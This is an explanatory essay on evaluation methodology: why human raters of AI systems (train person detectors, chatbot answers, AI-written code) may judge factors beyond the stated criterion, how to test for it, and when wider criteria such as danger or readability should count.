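Practice may weaken even strong connections in perception. Kahneman describes a picture of two horses that are the same size on the page, although the apparent depth of the scene makes one look larger. Most people can't help reporting the size the horses seem to have in the scene, but painters and experienced photographers do better. This suggests trained auditors might separate detection from danger better than Müller's participants did.

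### Where the explanations disagree

All of these explanations can be made to fit the lower ratings for dangerous misses. Their predictions would differ more clearly if the experiment's question explicitly told raters to ignore danger, or if its scale had room for extra credit.

| Explanation | Would danger still lower scores for misses after a sharper question? | Would detecting people in danger earn extra credit? |
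|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Less, if the wording makes raters notice what they are doing | Only if raters are judging safety, rather than how alarming a mistake is |
| Halo effect | Yes | Yes, if the detection improves their overall impression |
| Outcome severity | Yes | No |
| Reasonable reading | No | Yes, if they took the job to be preventing collisions |
| Cognitive anthropomorphism | Yes, unless the wording changes what they expect the AI to notice | Not for people who are easy to see |
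| Inseparable perception | Yes | Yes |

The evidence best supports outcome severity as the reason raters considered danger, with a loosely worded question the next most likely reason. Under either explanation, raters could penalise every miss and penalise dangerous ones more. The loose wording could also explain the missing credit, if raters understood that the task was detection but thought they could decide how much each mistake mattered. Nobody has varied the wording in a study like Müller's, so we can't use the existing ratings to choose between the two explanations.

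Substitution best explains the influence of style. Raters of text had a hard question to answer and an impression that was easy to form, and the summary scores closely followed that impression. The weak halo effect offers an explanation for why raters also marked some irrelevant answers as inaccurate. Severity explains little of style's influence, because a confident tone doesn't make a mistake less harmful.

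A model's reputation probably works like the weak halo effect. Before people use a chatbot, they have only a description of it, so it makes sense to infer its unknown qualities from that. These inferences should matter less as people gain experience, which fits the narrowing gap between oversold and undersold models with use. Reputation might still affect judgments of finished work. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1974 study by Landy and Sigall in which male students rated an essay higher when they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially if the essay was poor. The students could read the whole essay, so they didn't need to guess its quality.

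### Same picture, different danger

An experiment could separate the effect of severity from that of a reasonable reading of the instructions by varying the danger while keeping the picture the same. Suppose the tracks ahead of a train divide, and the AI has missed a person standing on the left branch. Half of the raters learn that the train will go left, and half that it will go right. The person is equally visible and far away for everyone, but only the first group sees someone in the train's path.

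Within each half, some raters would answer Müller's original question about how well the AI did its job. The others would get a strict instruction to deduct the same amount for every missed person and ignore where the train is going. Each rater should see only one version of a scene, so they can't remember an earlier score and repeat it. At the end, all raters would say whether they think danger ought to count, as some participants did in the study by Aiyer and colleagues.

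If the strict instruction removed the difference between left and right, the original question was probably too loose. If the difference remained even among raters who said danger should not count, severity would be the better explanation, because those raters would be breaking a rule they accepted. If it remained only among raters who said danger should count, they would have understood the instruction and disagreed with it.

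## How can one tell that raters are judging something else?

Raters seldom announce that they have gone beyond the stated criterion, so researchers have to work it out from the scores. A simple model of a rating shows what to look for:

rating = a + b × performance + c × off-task factor + error

Performance is how well the AI did its assigned task, and the off-task factor is whatever the researchers suspect, such as danger. The number a is a starting score, b is what raters give for each unit of performance, and c is what they add or take off because of the off-task factor. The error covers everything else, including chance. If c isn't zero, two outputs that do the task equally well but differ in the off-task factor get different ratings, even though the criterion excludes that factor. Regression, a standard statistical method, estimates a, b and c by finding the values that best fit a set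 of ratings.

### When danger and poor detection go together

c is easy to misestimate if the off-task factor tends to accompany poor performance. For example, a person detector might process 200 clips, each showing ten people, and find either six or eight people in each clip. One rater gives ten points for every person found and ignores danger, so a is 0, b is 10 and c is 0.

| Where the missed people are | Clips with six found (60 points each) | Clips with eight found (80 points each) | Average rating |
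|---|---|---|---|
| At least one on the tracks | 75 | 25 | 65 |
| All clear of the tracks | 25 | 75 | 75 |

The rater ignored danger, but the dangerous clips still score ten points lower on average because the detector did worse in them. When the detector found the same number of people in a dangerous clip and a safe one, both score 60 or both score 80, which correctly shows no penalty for danger. A second rater who takes off ten points for danger would average 55 on the dangerous clips and 75 on the safe ones. That 20-point gap is twice the real penalty.

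If the detector had found six people in every dangerous clip and eight in every safe one, no calculation could separate the effect of detection from the effect of danger, however many clips were rated. If the safe clips scored 20 points higher, raters might be giving ten points per person detected and no penalty for danger, or no credit for detection and a 20-point penalty for danger, or something in between.

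A poor measure of performance causes a less obvious mistake. Suppose the researchers miscount one clip in five, recording six as eight or eight as six. When they compare dangerous and safe clips with the same recorded count, they find a seven-point gap in the ratings from the rater who ignored danger. The gap appears because only five of the 65 dangerous clips recorded as "six found" are really eights, compared with 15 of the 35 safe ones.

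Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Both rise on hot days, so the link between them should vanish once researchers account for temperature. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt left a correlation of 0.33. Across 10,000 simulations, controlling for the ratings left a false link 92% of the time.

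Larger samples make this mistake more likely because even a small leftover effect can be mistaken for a finding. In another of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, with 30,000 observations and measures of conventionally acceptable reliability, researchers would find a nonexistent effect 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They recommend structural equation modelling, which allows for the noise in each measure but relies on its own assumptions.

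A count of missed people contains little noise. A score for the quality of a chatbot's answer contains a lot, so researchers who rely on one may blame style for what are really differences in quality. (Style control, the correction used on Arena, doesn't measure the quality of individual answers at all.)

The model also assumes that danger lowers every score by the same number of points. In the train experiments, danger lowered scores for misses but not for perfect detection, and a single value of c would hide this difference. Researchers can estimate c for faulty outputs only, or add a term that multiplies performance by the off-task factor.

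### Changing only the suspected factor

The most direct test is to prepare material in which performance is unrelated to the suspected factor. In a balanced design, every level of performance appears equally often with every level of the factor. For the imaginary detector, this would mean 50 clips in each of the four combinations. If the dangerous clips still scored lower, poor detection could not be the reason. Random miscounting would not create a false gap either.

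The result can mislead if danger varies together with something else, as it did with distance and group size in the train experiments. Müller recommends generating scenes in which each influence varies independently, using computer simulation if real footage is too scarce. Even then, moving a person from the platform to the rails also moves them towards the middle of the picture. Raters who see both versions may also guess what the study is about, so it is safer to show each rater only one.

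### Policy capturing

Psychologists who study job performance use a more developed form of this test, called policy capturing. They write profiles of imaginary employees, vary several qualities independently and ask managers to rate each profile. A regression on each manager's ratings then estimates how much weight that manager gave each quality.

*The Relative Importance of Task, Citizenship, and Counterproductive Performance to Global Ratings* (Rotundo and Sackett, 2002) used the method with 504 managers from 15 organisations in the United States and Canada. The managers supervised accountants, nurses, administrative assistants, cashiers or machine operators. Each profile had three sentences. One described the employee's core work, such as giving customers the right change. Another described what the researchers call citizenship, such as attending events that promote the organisation, and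 another counterproductive behaviour, such as arguing with coworkers.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers had 85 business students score a pool of such behaviours, then chose ones that varied by about the same amount in all three areas. They combined these behaviours at random into 32 profiles, so the areas were almost uncorrelated (0.05 at most). They shuffled the order of the sentences and repeated two profiles to check consistency. Managers rated each employee's overall performance from 1 to 5.

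On average, managers gave core work a weight of 0.50, citizenship 0.29 and counterproductive behaviour −0.52. A weight of 0.50 means that a profile one standard deviation better on core work scored half a standard deviation higher overall. Individual managers' weights for core work ranged from 0.02 to 0.79, and the researchers sorted the managers into three groups.

| What mattered most to the managers | Number of managers | Core work | Citizenship | Counterproductive behaviour |
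|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core work | 54 | 0.67 | 0.19 | −0.36 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 33 | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.68 |
| Both about equally | 417 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.53 |

Neither the organisation nor the managers' age, sex, education or experience consistently explained these differences. Two employees who behave identically could therefore get different ratings because they have different managers.

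Rotundo and Sackett had asked for overall performance, so these managers did not go beyond their instructions. To look for off-task factors, researchers could use the same profiles but tell managers to rate only core work. Any weight managers still gave the other two areas would be the c in the model. The same approach would work for AI if the profiles described or showed a system's outputs and raters were asked about one narrow task.

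Estimating a separate weight for each rater matters because opposite habits can cancel out in an average. If half the raters add ten points for a long answer and half subtract ten, the average effect of length is zero, even though every rater judged length.

The drawback is a long session. A common rule is to use about ten profiles for each weight, so three areas required about 30. Testing every way the areas might combine would have required about 70.

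Captured weights also depend on the profiles. Serious misconduct is rarer at work than it was in this experiment, and when the researchers adjusted their analysis to make it rare, its weight fell and the weight of core work rose. Written profiles are also easier to rate than real workers. Managers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.79 across the five jobs, compared with 0.52 in an earlier review of ordinary workplace ratings. So policy capturing shows what can affect a rating, but not how much it affects ratings in everyday use. *Analyzing Policy Capturing Data Using Structural Equation Modeling for Within-Subject Experiments (SEMWISE)* (Weijters and Baumgartner, 2019) presents a version of structural equation modelling for analysing such experiments.

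### Withholding what the criterion requires

Researchers can test this by withholding information that raters need to apply a criterion. For example, nobody can judge whether a translation is faithful without the original text, so one group of raters scores translations with the original and another scores the same translations without it. If the two groups' scores barely differ, the raters who had the original probably made little use of it.

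The news summaries gave a positive result, since their ratings were much the same with and without the article. That experiment also shows why agreement among raters can't replace this test. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Liu and colleagues found agreement of 0.22 among workers who had the article and 0.35 among those who didn't. Raters seem to find it easier to agree on whether a text looks good than on whether it covers an article.

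Similar scores don't always mean that raters ignored the information. The systems that write most smoothly may also cover the most, so careful and careless raters would rank them the same way. To check for this, researchers can include a few outputs in which smooth writing and good coverage don't go together, such as an elegant summary that omits the main event. If raters who have the article don't mark that summary down, they almost certainly weren't judging coverage.

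The test is easy to run because it needs only a second group of raters and no correct answers. But it doesn't identify what raters judged instead, and it is of little use for a person detector, because without the highlights there would be nothing to rate.

### Swapping in an answer to another request

If raters score several qualities at once, researchers can show them an answer that a model wrote to a different request. Beforehand, the researchers list the qualities whose scores should fall, such as relevance, and those whose scores shouldn't, such as spelling or factual accuracy. If a score falls when it shouldn't, this suggests that raters' opinion of the whole answer influenced it, as happened when workers marked irrelevant answers as inaccurate. Researchers can also use the swap to find raters who aren't paying attention. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, workers rated the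 swapped answer below the one beside it more than 97% of the time.

Their comparison used two different texts. Showing every rater the same text, half under the right request and half under the wrong one, would be more precise because both groups would see the same errors.

Raters can produce a positive result while following the instructions if the quality they are scoring depends partly on the request. Researchers should therefore ask a few raters what they took "accurate" to mean before concluding that they ignored the instructions. Also, raters who let a completely irrelevant answer affect their other scores might not do the same with a slightly rambling one.

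### Checking raters against experts

When correct answers exist but take time to find, experts can check a sample. Researchers then group the outputs by the factor they suspect, for instance into cautious, normal and confident answers, and compare the raters' judgments with the experts' in each group. Raters who are merely careless should miss about the same share of errors in every group, so if the share changes with tone, tone is probably affecting their judgments.

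Comparing raters with experts requires shares as well as differences, because raters who miss four errors in five will fall further behind wherever there are more errors to find, even if tone has no effect on them. In the data from Hosking and colleagues, the workers marked factual errors at 57% of the researchers' rate in cautious answers, 21% in normal ones and 9% in confident ones (calculated from their figures). The shares for simple and technical language were 20% and 24%. So the workers' rate relative to the researchers' varied greatly with tone but hardly at all with difficult vocabulary.

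Workers also seemed to overlook repetition in confident answers. They marked it in 1.2% of them, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. Spotting repetition doesn't require looking anything up, so this may mean that a confident tone does more than discourage fact-checking, though the researchers' 10.5% is only about six answers.

The experts are the weak point of this test, because they may also like a confident tone or know what the study is meant to find. Rewriting each claim in neutral wording before they check it can help. Experts may also apply a wider standard, so they need the same criterion as the raters. For example, a railway engineer who considers collisions would not reveal that lay raters are considering them too.

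### Collecting criteria together and apart

In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) tested whether raters confuse criteria when they score several at once. They took 100 texts from each of three systems that turn lists of facts into sentences, and had three online workers rate each text. Workers judged naturalness (whether a native speaker could have written it), informativeness (whether it gave all the useful facts) and overall quality.

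In one version, workers scored all three criteria in a single task. In the other, each criterion had its own task, and workers who judged naturalness didn't see the facts. The researchers also compared three ways of scoring. One was a six-point scale. Another was magnitude estimation, in which a worker gives a text twice the score of a reference text if it seems twice as good. The third was the researchers' own method, RankME, which adds a direct comparison among the texts. The table gives the correlations between criteria.

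| Pair of criteria | Scoring method | Collected together | Collected apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | Six-point scale | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Naturalness and quality | Magnitude estimation | 0.44 | −0.03 |
| Naturalness and quality | RankME | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | Six-point scale | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Informativeness and quality | Magnitude estimation | 0.48 | 0.71 |
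| Informativeness and quality | RankME | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | Six-point scale | 0.15 | −0.18 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | Magnitude estimation | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | RankME | 0.09 | −0.08 |

A correlation between criteria indicates a halo effect if it is high when raters score them together and low when they score them apart. Naturalness and quality fit this pattern. On the six-point scale, workers who scored everything together hardly agreed with one another about either criterion (0.07 and 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet the two scores rose and fell together. We would expect this if each worker formed their own impression of a text and gave it as both scores.

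The other results are harder to explain as a halo effect. Informativeness and quality became more closely correlated when workers scored them separately. Novikova and colleagues suggest this happened because workers saw the list of facts in both tasks. But the same reasoning casts doubt on the result for naturalness. When workers scored naturalness separately, they no longer saw the list of facts or the other questions, and either change could have lowered the correlation.

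A low correlation is not always a good sign either. The instructions included fluency in the definition of quality, so quality ratings should have correlated somewhat with naturalness ratings. A correlation near zero may mean that workers who saw the facts considered little else, or that all three systems wrote about equally fluently. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), a comparison of 20 systems and a baseline, also collected naturalness and quality ratings separately to keep their correlation low. Doing so makes sense only to the extent that the raters, rather than the texts, cause the correlation.

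Earlier questions can influence answers to later ones even without a halo. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores matched the error marks more closely when the same workers checked for errors first than when a separate group gave only overall scores. They interpret this as priming, meaning that seeing the list of errors influenced what workers cared about. Priming may be part of the reason, but the match was also closer because the same people made both judgments. A worker who wrongly believes that an answer contains an error will mark the error and lower the score.

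### Measuring expectations first

The output doesn't reveal what a rater expected, so researchers have to record expectations before people see any results. They ask each person how good they expect the system to be, let them use it, and then include both the expectation and the system's actual performance in a regression. If two people received equally good help and the one who expected more gives a higher rating, expectations have probably affected the score. High expectations can also lower ratings when people are disappointed. If some raters are generous to a famous model and others hold it to a higher standard, the two effects may cancel out in the average.

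People who expect a lot from a system may be well informed about it. Their expectations then correlate with its performance, and a noisy measure of performance creates the same false effect as the miscounted clips. Randomly giving people a flattering or unflattering description of the system solves this, provided that each group uses the same mix of systems. The analysis should use final ratings rather than changes in ratings. Asking people about their expectations may also affect their answers, because people like to appear consistent, so another group should not be asked.

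### Reading raters' reasons

Researchers can also ask raters to explain their scores, then sort the explanations into categories. Müller began with categories from the interviews with train drivers and adjusted them as she read. She counted each category at most once per explanation and calculated how often each participant used it. It is good practice to have a second person code a sample independently, without knowing the ratings. An explanation such as "I took off points because he could have been killed" counts as evidence that the rater judged something other than the task, but "It missed the man on the tracks" is too ambiguous to count.

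Raters' written reasons are most useful for discovering factors that nobody suspected. Researchers probably wouldn't have thought to test whether raters want an empty pram highlighted if participants hadn't written about it.

Raters' explanations of their scores are not enough evidence on their own. Raters may not know what affected them, like most of the students who watched the Belgian teacher, or may not want to admit that they judged something the instructions excluded. Hosking and colleagues doubt that asking raters to justify their scores will fully reveal their biases. Writing a justification can also change later scores, since a rater who has just explained one penalty may look for a reason to repeat it.

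Raters' explanations and scores are more informative together than separately. In the train study, researchers could look separately at the people who never mentioned danger. If these people also gave much lower scores for misses on the tracks, then danger (or something that accompanies it) affected more raters than the ones who mentioned it. If only people who often mentioned danger showed the effect, a few raters would account for most of the average effect. The published data include the coded explanations, so this analysis wouldn't require a new experiment.

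### Choosing a test

A team with no particular suspicion can start by asking raters to write down the reasons for their ratings of a few dozen outputs, then run a simple test of whether the stated criterion affects the ratings at all. A balanced experiment is worth the effort when the result will decide something important, such as whether a detector is fit for use on a train.

| Situation | Suitable test | Cost | What researchers must know in advance |
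|---|---|---|---|
| They can create or edit the outputs | Vary the suspected factor at equal performance | High, because they need matched material | How well each output does the task, and which factor they suspect |
| The criterion depends on a source text or other separate information | Withhold that information | Low, with a second group of raters | Which information the criterion requires |
| Raters score several qualities of an answer | Swap in an answer to another request | Low, since existing answers will do | Which qualities should stay the same |
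| Correct answers exist but take time to find | Compare raters with experts | High, because of the experts' time | Which factor they suspect |
| Scores for different criteria rise and fall together | Collect the criteria together and apart | Medium, with a separate task for each criterion | Whether the qualities are likely to go together in reality |
| Raters know the system's name or reputation | Measure expectations, preferably after random descriptions | Low for a question, medium for an experiment | How well the system performed for each person |
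| Nobody knows what might be affecting the ratings | Code written reasons | Medium, because people must write and read them | Only the stated criterion |

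## Does judging more make an evaluation wrong, or better?

Suppose a balanced experiment confirms that danger lowers raters' scores for a person detector. Whether this spoils the evaluation depends on how people use the scores. An engineer choosing between two versions of the detector wants to know which one finds more people. An official deciding whether a driverless train may carry passengers wants to know how likely it is to hit someone.

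### What makes a score valid

Researchers who study tests define validity as how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from a score. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of what the scores mean rather than of the test itself. A swimming test in a heated pool may be good evidence that a child can swim a length but poor evidence that the child would be safe in the sea, so it makes little sense to call the test valid without saying what for. Messick's account also covers ratings of performance, so it applies to people scoring an AI.

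A construct is the quality an evaluation is meant to measure. Messick names two main threats to measuring it. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores differ because of something other than the construct, as when weak readers lose marks on a history exam for facts they know because the questions are hard to read. Construct under-representation means the measure leaves out part of the construct, as when the exam asks only for dates. Messick thought every assessment suffers from both to some degree.

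An influence that is a flaw for one purpose can be useful for another. If an employer uses the history exam to predict who will do well in a job that involves a lot of reading, the complicated questions are no longer a problem. Messick also notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American teaching standards treat both as parts of a broader ability called mathematical power. He calls the question of what is irrelevant "tricky and contentious".

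Messick's best-known definition of validity, from 1989, covers both what people infer from scores and what they do with them. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that these are separate questions and need different evidence. For example, evidence that an exam measures knowledge of biology doesn't show that schools should require a pass for a diploma. That decision needs other evidence, such as evidence that the requirement keeps pupils in school, which doesn't show that the exam measures biology.

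For the train ratings, this disagreement is mostly about labels. A penalty for danger could make the ratings more valid for approving a train under Messick's account, but they would still be a poor measure of detection under Cizek's, however much they helped the official. Cizek's account has the practical advantage of discouraging people from publishing a safety judgment as a detection score.

Many AI evaluations don't clearly define the quality they measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems. More than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured or none at all, and nearly half had no argument or evidence that they measured it. If nobody has defined the quality, it is hard to say whether a rater has gone beyond it.

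Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that human ratings may not measure the intended quality either, so these ratings are not a safe way to fill this gap.

### A worse detector with a better score

The averages in *How Humans Evaluate AI Systems for Person Detection in Automatic Train Operation* show how much can depend on the purpose. Suppose detector A misses someone close to the train and on the tracks in 10% of image sequences. Detector B misses someone equally close but off the tracks in 20%. Both are otherwise perfect. In Experiment 1, raters gave perfect sequences 95.0 on average. When the missed person was hard to see, they gave 36.3 for a close miss on the tracks and 68.6 for a close miss off them. The two detectors would therefore score

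A: 0.9 × 95.0 + 0.1 × 36.3 = 89.1

B: 0.8 × 95.0 + 0.2 × 68.6 = 89.7

B comes out slightly ahead although it misses twice as often. A miss on the tracks takes off 58.7 points and a miss off the tracks takes off 26.4, so one miss on the tracks counts as much as 2.2 misses off them. B comes out ahead whenever that ratio is above two. The table repeats the calculation with Müller's other averages.

| Ratings used | Detector A | Detector B | Misses off the tracks that cost as much as one on them |
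|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, person hard to see | 89.1 | 89.7 | 2.2 |
| Experiment 1, person in plain sight | 90.0 | 88.7 | 1.6 |
| Experiment 2, person hard to see | 89.4 | 89.8 | 2.1 |
| Experiment 3, person hard to see | 90.7 | 91.6 | 2.5 |

The calculation assumes that an audit averages the sequence scores, that each flawed sequence gets the average score for its kind, and that raters would treat these detectors as they treated Müller's. The differences are far too small to rely on, and the order reverses when the missed person is clearly visible. So we can't predict from this example which detector would rank higher in a real audit, but it does show that the ranking can depend on how heavily raters weigh danger.

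For the engineer, a win for B is misleading because it would lead her to keep the version that fails in a fifth of the sequences and discard the one that fails in a tenth. The penalty for danger would also make scores harder to compare over time. If she tested detector A again on footage where everyone it missed was off the tracks, its score would rise from 89.1 to 92.4 without any change to the detector. She would want to know that A misses people on the tracks, but she could see that more clearly from a separate count.

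The official has more reason to welcome the penalty. Detector B missed nobody on the tracks, while A missed someone right in front of the train in one sequence out of ten. A plain count of misses would favour A because it leaves out part of what the official needs to measure, and the raters' concern about danger partly corrects for that.

But the ratings may still misstate the risk. An official might reasonably consider missing someone on the rails ten or a hundred times as serious as missing someone beside them, whereas Müller's raters treated it as about twice as serious. The ratings could also exaggerate the difference between the detectors. A train at full speed can't stop within 40 metres, so detecting someone that close might not save them, and the train may have other sensors that would have detected them earlier. A score of nearly 90 also sounds reassuring, but the official would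 probably reject both detectors.

### Judging a detector by what the car would do

Research on self-driving cars provides the best case for judging a detector by more than detection. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, score a detector by how much its errors would change a car's planned path. To do this, they trained a planner, a neural network that uses a map and the objects around a car to predict where the car will go. The training data were about 1.2 million recorded trajectories.

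For each scene, the planner makes one prediction from the objects that are really there and another from the objects the detector reported. Each prediction divides the area around the car into squares 30 centimetres wide and gives the probability that the car will be in each square at several moments over the next few seconds. If P(x) is the probability of position x given the real objects, and Q(x) is the probability given the detector's report, the difference between the predictions at one moment is

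D = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

where Σ means adding up the results for all positions. This is a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Adding up D for all the future moments gives the detector's score, the planning KL-divergence or PKL. A perfect detector scores zero, and higher scores are worse.

Imagine a simplified case with only two possible positions, stopped before a crossing or already past it. Someone is on the crossing, so with the real objects the planner gives a 90% probability of stopping. If the detector misses that person, the probability falls to 10%, and

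D = 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.9) = 1.76

using natural logarithms. If the detector instead misses a parked car at the side of the road, and the probability of stopping falls only from 90% to 88%, D is about 0.002. A plain count would treat both errors as one miss.

PKL penalised detectors more for missing nearby or fast vehicles, although nobody programmed it to give those vehicles more weight. The nuScenes Detection Score, a standard measure that combines the share of correct detections with errors in position, size, direction and speed, stayed roughly the same whichever vehicles the detectors missed.

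Philion and colleagues then checked whether PKL matched human judgment. They added artificial errors to real traffic scenes and looked for cases where PKL and the nuScenes score ranked two sets of errors differently. Online workers watched two-second animations of the same scene with each set and chose the more dangerous one. Their choices matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses over 75 scenes.

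The result shows that a wider judgment can capture something useful that a standard score misses. It doesn't show that people ignore instructions to judge only detection, because these workers were asked about danger. Some comments also suggested that workers had misunderstood the task, and agreement with the public doesn't prove that PKL predicts accidents. Philion and colleagues don't want PKL to replace other measures. False detections of people on the pavement make little difference to a car waiting at a traffic light, but a driverless taxi has to identify who is there.

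### From a changed path to its cost

A detection error can change a car's path without making it worse. A car might take a long detour around a traffic cone that isn't there and lose a few seconds, while a much smaller change of path could end in a collision. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, therefore measure how a detection error changes the value the planner assigns to its options.

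In one of Li and Yang's examples, a cone stands beside the car's path. The planner assigns no penalty to driving on and a 5-point penalty to braking hard, so driving on rates better by 5. The detector then wrongly places the cone in the path, where hitting it would carry a 10-point penalty. Braking now rates better by 5, so the error has shifted the difference between the two actions by 10 points. Li and Yang compare the truly best action with every alternative in this way and use the largest harmful shift as the score.

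Li and Yang also had ten drivers judge which detection error was worse in each of 258 pairs of scenarios. Where the measures disagreed, the drivers sided with Li and Yang's measure over the nuScenes score 82% of the time, and over PKL 61% of the time.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use physical units instead. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. If the object is stationary and R metres ahead, the car is travelling at v metres per second and it takes t seconds to react, the required braking is

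v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

A car travelling at 14 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at 1.8 metres per second squared to stop before an object 60 metres ahead, and at 3.8 for one 30 metres ahead. For an object that isn't there, the score is the speed the car would lose by braking for it. In one recording, braking for a phantom vehicle that lasted 19 seconds would have slowed the car by 26 kilometres per hour. Because misses and false alarms are scored separately, nobody has to decide how many unnecessary stops are as bad as one collision.

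In two driving datasets, 65% to 93% of detection errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. If those thresholds are sensible, most of the errors in a plain count matter little to the car's safety.

However, planner-based measures don't always predict driving better. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 detectors in the same simulated car on 36 routes in heavy traffic. Ignoring the sign, the correlation with the number of collisions was 0.90 for average precision, the usual measure of detection accuracy, and 0.91 for the nuScenes score. It was only 0.77 and 0.65 for two measures of how far detection errors moved the planned path.

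Those two measures were simpler than PKL or Li and Yang's, and 16 detectors with one planner are not many. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a wider measure must be closer to reality. When Schreier and colleagues made the simpler adjustment of giving nearby objects more weight in average precision, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955. But its correlation with a broader driving score fell, because that score also depends on the car completing its route, and an overcautious car can avoid collisions without getting far.

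### Should an AI combine detection and danger too?

Müller defends the raters. At the end of her study, she also suggests that developers might try to build AI systems that combine detection and danger as people do, instead of treating the raters' difficulty in separating the two as a shortcoming.

Assigning a single system to both detect people and judge danger would remove the original mismatch. Such a system might also be more useful on a train, since drivers consider much more than whether someone is there. But the way people process images is a weak reason to build a machine that does the same. With separate components, engineers can find out whether a train failed to detect someone or detected them and misjudged the danger. With a combined system, this could be much harder to establish after an accident.

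Müller's raters would also be poor examples for an AI to copy. They relied mostly on where people were standing, and an AI that learned from their scores might give too little weight to a child running towards the tracks. Her suggestion is a better reason to study how drivers judge danger than to train AI on lay people's ratings.

### Code that passes its tests

Software offers a similar case. Many benchmarks count a programming task as solved if the AI's code passes a set of automatic tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared such tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The AI's code often worked but had too few tests of its own, poor formatting or other quality problems. METR staff examined 15 submissions and found none that a project could adopt without changes. They estimated that a person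 would need 42 minutes on average to fix one, and 26 minutes even when the code had passed the tests.

In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI, most of which had passed the automatic tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had adopted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower on average than they did on the automatic tests, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been adopted.

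Some of the reviewers' reasons concerned the assigned task, and others went beyond it. Some changes didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, which means the tests had missed failures in the task itself. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Readability has no bearing on whether code fixes a fault, but it matters a great deal to the people who will have to maintain the code. METR had asked the reviewers to judge as they normally would, so they were following their instructions. Like the workers who judged danger, the reviewers show the value of a wider criterion but tell us little about how people treat a narrow one.

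Automatic tests can also introduce construct-irrelevant variance. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a correct solution that works differently. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Reviewers looked at rejected code for 27 problems and found valid code for only one of them.

METR's figures describe models released between 2024 and late 2025, which had one attempt and no chance to respond to criticism. The figures are weak evidence about current models. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also advised against using the benchmark, partly because of growing contamination, meaning that models may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training.

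### The trouble with private weights

Even if danger or readability should count, there are good reasons not to let each rater decide how much. In the example of the two detectors, one miss on the tracks counted as much as 2.2 misses off them. Nobody chose that number, and it would not appear in an audit report where a railway engineer could dispute it. The weights inside Philion and colleagues' planner are hard to interpret too, but other researchers can rerun the planner and get the same answer. They can also add an imaginary object to a scene, move it around and see how the score changes.

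Raters also differ in how much weight they privately give to each quality. The managers in Rotundo and Sackett's experiment gave very different weights to the same behaviour, and METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of the human code that their own projects had once accepted. If one group of raters scores detector A and another scores detector B, a difference in scores may come from the raters rather than the detectors. Using an AI judge instead may not help, because Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that language models often apply their own interpretation of a criterion and confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance.

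Judging consequences can also mean blaming a component for the design of the system around it. Li and Yang compare two cars travelling at 14 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle that the detector has missed. One brakes gently for comfort and needs about 30 metres to stop, while the other brakes harder and needs about 20. For the gentle car, the worst place to miss the obstacle is 30 metres ahead. At 20 or 25 metres, it would have crashed even with perfect detection. For the other car, detection at 25 metres would have prevented the crash. A score based on consequences would therefore depend on how hard the car brakes, which the detector's developers don't control.

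Having raters judge danger also risks counting it twice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a method by Michael Kane that treats validation as an argument that moves in steps from an observed performance to a score, then to performance on similar tasks, then to performance in the real world, and finally to a decision. A railway would normally consider danger in the later steps, along with information about the train's speed, brakes and other sensors. If raters have already lowered the score for danger and the official doesn't know it, the danger will count against the detector again.

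### When should an extra consideration count?

An extra consideration should count only if it matters to the decision people will base on the score. Danger matters when an official is deciding whether to approve a train, but not when an engineer wants the detector that finds the most people. Readability matters when a project will adopt the code. A chatbot's confident tone doesn't help someone who wants to know whether its answer is true.

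Raters also need enough information to judge the consideration well. METR's reviewers knew their own projects and what it takes to maintain them. Müller's raters could see where people were standing but didn't know how quickly the train could stop, so they could tell that missing a person on the tracks looked bad, but not whether a better detector would have prevented an accident.

The evaluation's organisers should set the weight beforehand and apply it to every system, as Volk and colleagues do for cars. They should also check that no later step in the evaluation already covers the same consideration. If they use the score to hold a component's developers responsible, it should include only what those developers can change.

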